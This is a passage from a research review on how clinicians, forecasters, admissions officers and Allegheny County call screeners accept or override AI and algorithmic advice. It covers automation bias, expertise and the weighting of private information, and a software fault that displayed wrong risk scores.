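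By the same arithmetic, the AI raised 23 false alarms and missed 51 cancers, so it was wrong about 74 of the 500 women. Consultants overrode it in 49% of the readings where it was wrong and 10% of those where it was right, compared with 48% and 14% for senior residents and 42% and 15% for junior residents. All three grades were much more likely to reject bad advice than good, and the consultants were somewhat better at telling them apart. Unlike the ear professors, who had rejected advice more often, the consultants overrode the AI slightly less often than the residents did, in 16% of readings compared with 19%.

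Even the consultants were wrong slightly more often than right when they overrode the AI, but their accuracy depended on the direction of the override. When they reported a cancer that the AI had not flagged, they were right in 66 of 83 readings (80%), compared with 72% for senior residents and 63% for junior residents. When they reported no cancer where the AI had flagged one, they were right in only 79 of 236 readings (33%), and the residents did a little worse.

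Those dismissals look worse than they would in a clinic, because half the women had cancer and the radiologists hadn't been told this. If only one woman in 100 had cancer and everyone's error rates stayed the same, about 98% of the consultants' dismissals and about 97% of the juniors' would be right. The few wrong ones would still be the most serious errors, since each would be a missed cancer. The share of overrides that are right depends on the mix of cases as well as on the skill of the person overriding, so the share found in an experiment like this one can't be applied to ordinary screening.

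### Experts who gained nothing by disagreeing

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and endoscopists look for early signs of cancer on video. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos alone and then again with AI.

Four participants counted as experts. When the AI was right and participants changed their answers, experts switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 5 of 21 cases, and non-experts in 6 of 76. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is based on just 11 such switches. Roser and colleagues suggest algorithm aversion as the explanation. That is possible, but in these cases the expert had already reached the AI's answer on her own and then abandoned it, much as the ear clinicians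 sometimes did. The same switches could occur if experts changed their minds on a second viewing, without any dislike of algorithms.

The cases in which the endoscopists first disagreed with the AI are more telling. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, experts kept their answer in 13 of 18 cases (72%) and non-experts in 37 of 52 (71%), so experts were no better at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, experts kept their answer in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%). Experts kept their first answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

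The "experts" were only slightly more accurate than the non-experts on these videos. The published counts imply that, without AI, they were right 71% of the time and non-experts 68%. They averaged 15 years' practice and 71 Barrett's cases a year, compared with 10 years and 60 cases for the non-experts. They were also more confident than the non-experts, whether or not they were right. When Roser and colleagues interviewed participants, many couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". There is little sign that these feelings predicted the AI's errors. The intensive care nurses' feelings did predict infections, though the nurses couldn't explain them at first either.

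This makes it hard to apply a recommendation that Jackson and colleagues quote from a study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues. The study recommends that experts ignore the AI when they have high confidence in their first diagnosis. That advice is sound if confident experts are usually right, but an endoscopist who feels sure regardless of her accuracy would ignore the AI even when she needed it.

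Grade may be the wrong way to identify people who can catch an AI's mistakes. In *Reply to*, a comment by other researchers, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) grouped clinicians by measured accuracy instead. The clinicians had judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its answers. Of 109 participants, the 15 best were more accurate than the AI, which was right 80.4% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in only 14 of 26 cases. The 20 least accurate clinicians kept theirs in 18 of 24 such cases.

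The table compares the three studies, covering only cases in which the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's. I count a case as a rejection of wrong advice only if the final answer was right.

| | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | Rejected the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ear professors | 11 of 13 (85%) | up to 15 of 63 (24%) |
| Ear senior residents | 14 of 19 (74%) | up to 16 of 168 (10%) |
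| Ear junior residents | 8 of 17 (47%) | up to 40 of 219 (18%) |
| Barrett's experts | 13 of 18 (72%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| Barrett's non-experts | 37 of 52 (71%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |
| Most accurate skin clinicians | 14 of 26 (54%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Least accurate skin clinicians | 18 of 24 (75%) | 52 of 104 (50%) |

Someone who knew when the AI was wrong would have a high number in the left column and a low number in the right. The ear professors and senior residents come closest to this. The most accurate skin clinicians show almost no gap between the columns, and their errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 diagnoses when they had the AI's advice. Part of that rise may be chance. Each clinician made only about 14 diagnoses, so the top group probably included some who had been lucky and would have scored lower on a second reading even without the AI.

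### Deliberately wrong advice

An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so these comparisons rest on few cases. Some researchers have deliberately added errors to get more cases.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

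The radiologists, unlike the other doctors, rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it. The label did not significantly affect either group's diagnoses, so an expert's opinion of AI advice may not reliably predict whether she will follow it.

With wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. Specialist training therefore seems to have given some protection against wrong advice, though nobody diagnosed these X-rays without advice, and some of the doctors would have got them wrong anyway.

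Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who went wrong both times "susceptible", and found that none of the personal characteristics they measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors these would be. Two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person. Judging by the percentages, radiologists went wrong on about half of the cases with bad advice. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about a quarter would have gone wrong twice by chance, which is close to the 28% in the study.

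Experience protected people more clearly against wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study's design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

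| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Moderately experienced radiologists were only five points more accurate than the inexperienced. A hospital that checked its staff's accuracy only on cases the AI got right would miss these differences. The results suggest that a department relying on a human reader to catch the AI's errors needs someone very experienced, and that even this reader will miss many of them.

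The setting may have exaggerated the effect. After the first ten, the suggestions were wrong far more often than the readers had reason to expect, and a radiologist who used a product for months might notice that it was unreliable. Experience in one branch of medicine also does not necessarily carry over to another. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on finding collapsed lungs in chest images, reports that fully qualified emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI help.

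Explanations of the AI's advice have not reliably helped people resist its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues' review includes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 418 clinicians worked through written cases. Incorrect advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not affect their performance. Two other studies in the review suggest that experts and novices may use explanations differently. In one, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was unsure of its recommendation. In the other, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

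Most of this research used systems that suggest a label for an image or a case. LLMs can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to resist. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested LLM advice on AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who saw error-free recommendations with physicians who saw some erroneous ones. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 physicians took part after 20 hours of training that covered how to spot an LLM's errors. Each worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. The graders did not know which version a physician had seen, as the protocol, *Trust or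 Verify?*, specifies.

AI-Rx reports that the physicians still anchored on confident recommendations, and concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. But the design only shows how trained physicians responded to errors. There was no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The experiment also varied the advice but not the physicians' seniority, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced physicians would have resisted the errors better than new ones.

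### Learning that the aid is wrong

In all these experiments, clinicians had to spot errors case by case. At work they also see how some cases turn out, and an experienced person might learn from this more quickly that an aid is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians do this, using an invented disease and drug.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

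The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. They overrated the drug for the patients labelled highly sensitive, with an average rating of 69.5, but were nearly correct for the rest, with an average of 51.

The physicians' own treatment decisions made the label look right. At those rates of treatment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the other 30, because she had treated fewer patients in the second group. To discover the mistake, she had to compare recovery among the treated patients in each group rather than total recoveries.

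A second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the totals were the same in both groups however many patients the physician treated. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero.

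The participants had on average more than ten years' professional experience. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical experience doesn't seem to have removed the error. But they did not put physicians and lay people in the same experiment, or test whether physicians with longer careers did better than those with shorter ones. Because the disease was invented, participants could not use what they knew about real patients. A doctor who knows nothing about a disease may be right to begin by trusting a classification system, since hospitals normally test such systems before using them, but her rating of the drug after observing 60 patients is harder to defend.

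### Forecasters and technicians

Outside medicine, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, compared lay people with national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs. Both groups could revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The professionals relied on the algorithm less than the lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Lay people in the research generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Gaube and colleagues note that this preference faded among people with high expertise.

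The professionals' experience may have taught them a lot about security but also made them too reluctant to take advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury (2022) argue that experience has two such effects on people who work with an algorithm. It makes them better at recognising bad advice, but most of this improvement comes early in a career. It also makes them more averse to accepting advice, including good advice, and this effect is strongest among the most experienced. The benefit of the algorithm should therefore rise with experience at first and then fall.

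In one experiment, corporate IT support workers resolved some problems by hand and others with an algorithmic tool. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool than without it. Further analysis suggested that the most experienced workers were the best able to make up for the tool's weaknesses, but they tended to reject its advice. In interviews, they said they felt more accountable for what might go wrong if they followed it.

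The ear study fits this account fairly well. The professors were the best at rejecting wrong answers, but the senior residents were the most accurate because they also accepted the right ones. The mammography study does not fit it, because the consultants rejected good advice less often than any other grade. Allen and Choudhury's explanation may help account for the difference, since a worker's sense of accountability depends on her job as well as her experience, and the radiologists in Singapore were not accountable to patients for their experimental readings.

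## Experiments in which the person knows more than the model

The ear specialists in Seoul saw only the images that the AI also analysed, so they had no contextual knowledge to draw on. To test such knowledge, researchers have to control which information the person can see but the model can't use.

### X-rays with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. Each X-ray came by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists this.

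The patient's history can resolve ambiguities in the image. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each disease, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers made an answer key by averaging the opinions of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the key. A radiologist who gave 30% for a disease that the key marked as absent had an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.22.

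Most of the radiologists assessed each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI.

| What the researchers added | Distance from the AI's prediction | Distance from the answer key |
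|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction | Fell by 18.3% | No significant change |
| The clinical history | No significant change | Fell by 4.0% |

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved towards its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. A formula that combined an unaided radiologist's report with the AI's prediction in the best way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

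The history helped, so the radiologists had useful knowledge that the AI lacked. But the gain was only 4%. The five specialists who set the answer key had read the same histories, so part of that gain could come from the radiologists agreeing with them.

The condition in which radiologists had both the history and the AI matters most for the question of overrides. If the history helped them work out when the AI was wrong, the AI should have helped them more than it helped radiologists with only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference, although the history did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

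### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's average effect was close to zero because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but worse when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who used the predictions correctly would not lose accuracy even then, since she could ignore an uninformative prediction.

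To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula:

log odds of the final judgement = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds of the radiologist's own judgement)

A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. If the radiologist updates correctly by Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the evidence term includes only what the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows.

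In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They therefore gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and failed to subtract the part of it that they had already seen for themselves.

Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist looking at an X-ray alone puts this patient's chance at 50%, and the AI's prediction is also 50%. Taken alone, that prediction quadruples the odds of disease. The right response depends on where it came from:

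| Source of the AI's prediction | Correct answer | Answer with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same shadow that worried the radiologist | 50% | 59% |
| Independent signs that she missed | 80% | 59% |

She gives the same answer in both cases. Her answer is a little too high when the AI has only repeated her own evidence and much too low when the AI has supplied new evidence.

The radiologist can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually gives a shadow like this one an 80% chance of disease, but this time gives 50%. That is low for such a shadow, so it should make her less worried, but she may take it as evidence of disease because it is well above the 20% average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that anyone who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence would have moved in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments. In those, the AI increased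 the radiologists' error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, such a person would have moved in the right direction and not too far, and the AI reduced error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they would have moved in the right direction but might have gone too far, and error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to an increase in error of about 0.002, which is close to zero.

The researchers chose this estimation method after registering their plans for the experiment, so the figures for *b* and *d* deserve more caution than the effects of the AI and the history, which come from a direct comparison of the four conditions. The idea that people neglect overlap also has support from theory. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who has her own information and receives an AI's recommendation. How much the AI helps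 her depends partly on what it adds to her own information, and neglecting the overlap can leave her worse off.

The AI also made radiologists less accurate in cases where they had been confident without it that a disease was absent. This gives some support to the advice from skin cancer research that confident experts should ignore the AI, although that advice looked doubtful for the endoscopists. Ordinary variation between readings may explain part of the drop in accuracy, because a radiologist who gives an unusually low probability once will tend to give a higher one next time, even without an AI.

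About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the same experiment, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found that people responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

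If these mistakes can't be corrected, a hospital may do better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists actually behaved, the AI should decide the cases on which it is confident, and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. If the radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own information, the uncertain cases would have been the best ones on which to show it to them. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, the best policy for uncertain cases was to let people see the AI's prediction and then decide, although seeing it added a negligible benefit. Hiding the aid should therefore be tested in each workplace before it is adopted there.

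### Naive advice weighting

A radiologist can't easily tell which part of an AI's prediction repeats what she has already seen. Other contextual knowledge is easier to separate from the information an algorithm uses. For example, a shop manager who knows that a festival is coming to town can be fairly sure that a sales algorithm has no record of it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* whether people with such knowledge depart from an algorithm at the right moments.

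Their hypothesis was that people take an average:

final forecast = *w* × algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × own forecast

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. A sensible forecaster would vary it from case to case, following the algorithm when she knows nothing extra and departing from it when she does. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong use the term "naive advice weighting" for keeping *w* about the same whether or not she has valuable knowledge.

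Suppose the manager forecasts sales of two products. She tends to guess 20 units too high. She also knows that the festival will add 60 units to the sales of one of them.

| | Ordinary product | Festival product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
| Average of the two (*w* = 0.5) | 110 | 140 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus her festival adjustment | 100 | 160 |

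By averaging, she moves away from the algorithm's forecast for the ordinary product, where she has no extra knowledge, and stays too close to it for the festival product, where she does. No other fixed weight gets both products right. With *w* = 0.25, she forecasts the festival product exactly but forecasts 115 for the ordinary one. With *w* = 1, she gets the ordinary product right but falls 60 units short on the festival product. As in the 1,000-case example, she gets the full benefit of her knowledge only if she leaves the algorithm's forecasts unchanged in the other cases.

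The example also shows how a veteran can appear to know when to disagree. Suppose she and a newcomer have the same knowledge and the same habit of guessing high, but she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.25 and the newcomer gives it 0.75. The veteran then forecasts 160 for the festival product, and the newcomer forecasts 120. Anyone who looked only at that product would think the veteran had better judgement, though she discounts the algorithm just as heavily when she has no reason to. A lower acceptance rate, like the ear professors', could also come from a general habit of discounting the AI.

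In an experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, online participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

Two remedies reduced prediction error. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, reduced error by 25%, because people became better at choosing when and how to depart from the forecast. Error fell by 34% in a further experiment that steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to deviate.

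The second remedy, in the last row of the table, is to change the question that people answer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) had already proposed this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. An organisation would ask people how far the algorithm should adjust for information they have that it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The three researchers proved, in simplified models, that random human error makes this method the more accurate one. The manager's full forecast includes her mistakes about ordinary demand as well as her knowledge of the festival, but if she gives only the adjustment, those mistakes are left out.

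Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses takes little effort, and it could matter in child protection. The Allegheny screener who knew that a father was in jail could make good use of that fact only if she had some idea that his records had raised the score. But the radiology experiment suggests that the benefit may be limited. Its radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to pass a comprehension test before starting, yet having the patient's history did not make them better at using the AI's predictions. Perhaps they would have done better if asked only to adjust those predictions. However, a radiologist's task is harder to divide up than the shop manager's, because a cough changes what a shadow on the X-ray probably means rather than adding a fixed amount to the probability of disease.

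### Two scores for the same applicant

College admissions officers read far more about an applicant than a model can use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's score could still sway them. The field experiment covered 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall but often disagreed about individuals. For each application, a random draw decided which model's score appeared beside the file, as a number from 1 (least likely to be admitted) to 10 (most likely). Officers didn't know which model had produced it. This design avoided deliberately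 giving some applicants a score from a model known to be inferior, which would have been unethical.

The models used grades, courses, essays, activities and personal details. They did not use recommendation letters, school counsellors' reports or information about the university's other priorities in putting together a class. They also left out standardised test scores, which applicants no longer had to submit.

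The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), by about two points on average. In this group, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher of the two scores and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance.

Admission rates rose steadily from the lowest scores to the highest, so decisions tracked the score closely, in the sense used for child-protection scores. The officers and the models used the same grades and essays, and strong applicants did well with both. When the score changed by chance and the file stayed the same, decisions barely changed. Decisions can therefore track a score closely even when people take little notice of it. If the researchers had looked only at records, they would probably have concluded that officers relied on the score.

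The result is consistent with a modest influence, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues reasonably say that they can rule out effects much larger than one point. But the university was admitting only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase would mean about a quarter more admissions. Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who had a better chance of admission, the estimated effect was half a point in the opposite direction.

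If officers had been following the score, its influence should have grown with the gap between the two models. Lee and colleagues report no such pattern, but their table reverses the sign of the effect at each size of gap for applicants to whom the model trained on one year's data gave the higher score. The admission rates in the same table give these corrected effects, combining both groups:

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of seeing the higher score (percentage points) |
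|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 |

The effect still doesn't grow steadily, and the figure for a gap of five depends on only about 12 admissions. The figure for a gap of three is harder to dismiss. The university admitted about 4% of those applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower. With this many comparisons, one may show a large difference by chance, but this result is a reason not to claim that the score had no influence.

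The officers, who had richer information than the model, did not simply follow whichever score appeared. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The university had encouraged both responses by presenting the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cutoff for admission or rejection.

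Neither explanation requires the officers to have known better than the models. An officer who never looked at the score would have produced the same result, whether she judged the files well or carelessly. Admissions decisions also have no correct answers to check them against. Because the experiment did not compare officers by experience, it can't show whether a newcomer would have paid more attention to the score. It shows that people in a real workplace can have richer information than an aid and also resist it, but not that one caused the other.

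### Stakes, time pressure and local knowledge

The radiology experiment could not harm patients, because their own doctors had already treated them. The radiologists had no explicit time limit and no queue of urgent scans. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so low stakes do not seem to have made them careless. But they may still have responded to the AI differently than they would in a hospital. A radiologist who could be sued over a missed cancer may be less willing to dismiss an AI's warning than one reading old cases for a fee.

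Local knowledge is even harder to reproduce. The radiologists could use only what the researchers put on the screen, and all the patients were new, with no earlier X-rays. An old image showing that a suspicious shadow has been there for years can be one of the most useful things a radiologist has. Participants in the forecasting experiments already had their private information and only had to decide how to use it, whereas a hotline screener first has to get it from a nervous caller and then judge whether it is true. If experience helps mainly with finding such facts, experiments that supply them to everyone will miss most of its value.

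Researchers can keep the stakes and the workload by studying a real office, as Lee and colleagues did, but then they cannot tell what each person knew. Typed notes and test results suit an experiment because everyone can receive the same ones. This also makes them among the easier facts to add to a future model, once developers get permission to use them. A radiologist may learn by phoning the referring doctor that the patient had surgery last month, and that kind of information is much harder to include in an experiment or a model.

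## Call-screening records from Allegheny County

For thousands of real referrals, Allegheny County's records show which score appeared on the screen, who took the call and whether the county investigated. They leave out most of what screeners hear on the phone. A software fault made the tool display wrong scores for about two and a half years, so researchers can also see what staff did when the scores were wrong.

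### What the tool predicts and what the screener sees

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses information that public agencies already hold about the people in a referral: their earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, dealings with the justice system and use of behavioural health services. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

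That version had one model for the risk of placement outside the home and another for the risk of a new report. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 by dividing the predictions into twenty groups of equal size. If a referral involved several children, it calculated both scores for each child but displayed only the highest. Showing only the highest score helps explain why the displayed scores averaged about 13 and not 10.5. It also meant a screener who saw a 17 couldn't tell from the number which child it belonged to, or whether it referred to a placement or a new report.

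The screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag for any placement score of 18 or more, and only a supervisor could drop a flagged referral. A score of 20 for the risk of another report did not trigger the flag if the placement score was below 18. In the tool's first 17 months, staff investigated only 66% of the flagged cases in which they had a choice.

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse, so call screeners in Allegheny County can use their discretion only for suspected neglect and other concerns short of abuse. Because researchers exclude the required investigations, their findings don't show how screeners would treat the most serious allegations.

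The tool has changed since the period that researchers have studied most closely. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates Version 1 to August 2016 and Version 2 to December 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that Version 2 had different predictors and a different modelling method, and came with new county policies on its use. Cheng and Chouldechova's data run from December 2016 to December 2019, so they include both versions.

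The county still uses the tool. Later versions predict only removal from the home within two years, because a high score for the likelihood of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Under the rules in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services review, a screener now sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven, she sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is to drop the report. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. This description is imprecise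 because the model is trained to predict removal, and a court can remove a child who would not have been harmed or leave a child at home who will be.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

The fault was in the database queries that fetched a family's details during the call. Some returned zero when the true figure was higher, so the model could treat a family with several earlier referrals as having none. The county fixed the queries in February 2019. Screeners didn't know about the problem until then, but they could find the correct figures in ClientView, the database they searched before making a decision.

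The county later recalculated the scores with the right inputs. The scores originally shown were usually the same as the corrected scores or close to them, and those that differed were usually too low.

This gave researchers a natural experiment, in which events outside their control varied what they wanted to study. Deliberately showing hotline staff false scores would have been unethical. Suppose two groups of referrals all show a 12, but the corrected score is 12 for one group and 17 for the other. If screeners go by the displayed score alone, they will investigate both groups equally often. Any difference has to come from something else they know about the families.

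In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova made this comparison with records from August 2016 to December 2017. Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those with an understated score and about 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have had a mandatory flag, staff investigated about the same proportion regardless of what the screen showed, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

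Later events suggest that these extra investigations were worthwhile. When staff investigated a case with an understated score in the 11 to 15 range, the county later provided services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. The investigators who visit a family never see the score, so it can't have influenced them, but they can be influenced by the same family history that influenced the screener.

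It's less clear that the screeners noticed the tool's mistakes. The fault could only change a count to zero if it had been above zero, so it tended to affect families with a history. A screener who never looked at the score but always investigated families with long records would have produced the same pattern as one who realised the score was too low.

In a 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared referrals with understated scores to others that had the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Staff would have investigated the understated referrals less often than the others if they had simply followed the score on the screen, and equally often if they had reproduced the corrected score. They actually investigated the understated referrals more often, with odds about 1.7 times as high, enough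 to raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%. Investigations of understated referrals were also more likely to lead to services or to a reopened case, with odds about 2.8 times as high.

The researchers' explanation is that the fault affected families who were riskier in ways that even the corrected score missed. They could partly predict the size of a score's error from other details of the referral, so the errors weren't random. The comparison therefore can't be used to measure how much staff corrected the tool, although it does show that they weren't following it blindly.

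These are corrective overrides in that the displayed score was wrong and the screeners decided against it. But much of what the screeners knew was probably in the records that the model was supposed to use, so the overrides don't show that they knew anything a working model would lack. They did replace information that a faulty aid had lost, which is valuable because software faults are common.

Staff may have been worse at resisting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff investigated 57% of cases with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 66% of flagged cases overall, which suggests some resistance. The 2022 analysis instead compared mistakenly flagged referrals with similar unflagged ones, and staff seemed to investigate too many of the flagged referrals. Those investigations also led to services less often. The two comparisons can both be right,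 because 57% can be lower than the rate for correct flags and still higher than the rate would have been without a flag. However, the 2022 analysis had only 41 mistakenly flagged referrals, and neither of its results met the researchers' threshold for significance. Staff may also have investigated some of these referrals because dropping a flagged one required paperwork.

### How closely seniors and juniors track the score

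Nearly all the screeners working in the tool's first months had learned to screen calls without it, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether later recruits would be as good at correcting it. Cheng and Chouldechova could investigate this because their records covered two more years and identified who screened each referral. Of the 28,736 referrals, the 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool arrived, handled 11,680, the 16 juniors handled 9,803, and the 49 temps handled 7,253.

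The senior screeners took the tool into account. After it was introduced, the county investigated about as many cases as before but chose different ones. It investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for a mandatory flag, up from 58%. Decisions also moved closer to the score among screeners who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after the introduction, according to the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The question is whether these screeners follow the score less closely than those who have always worked with one.

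Cheng and Chouldechova used a regression, which estimates how much each factor is associated with the decision while the others stay the same. In simplified form, it is:

chance of investigation = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × junior + *d* × (junior × score) + controls

"Junior" is 1 if a junior screener took the call and 0 if a senior did. Two similar terms cover the temps. When a senior takes the call, the chance of investigation rises by *b* for each extra point of the score. When a junior takes it, the chance rises by *b* + *d*, so if *d* is positive, juniors follow the score more closely than seniors do. The controls include the number, ages and sex of the children and alleged perpetrators, the types of allegation, whether the caller was legally required to report, the month, and the supervisor. The score is the one shown on the screen, including any error.

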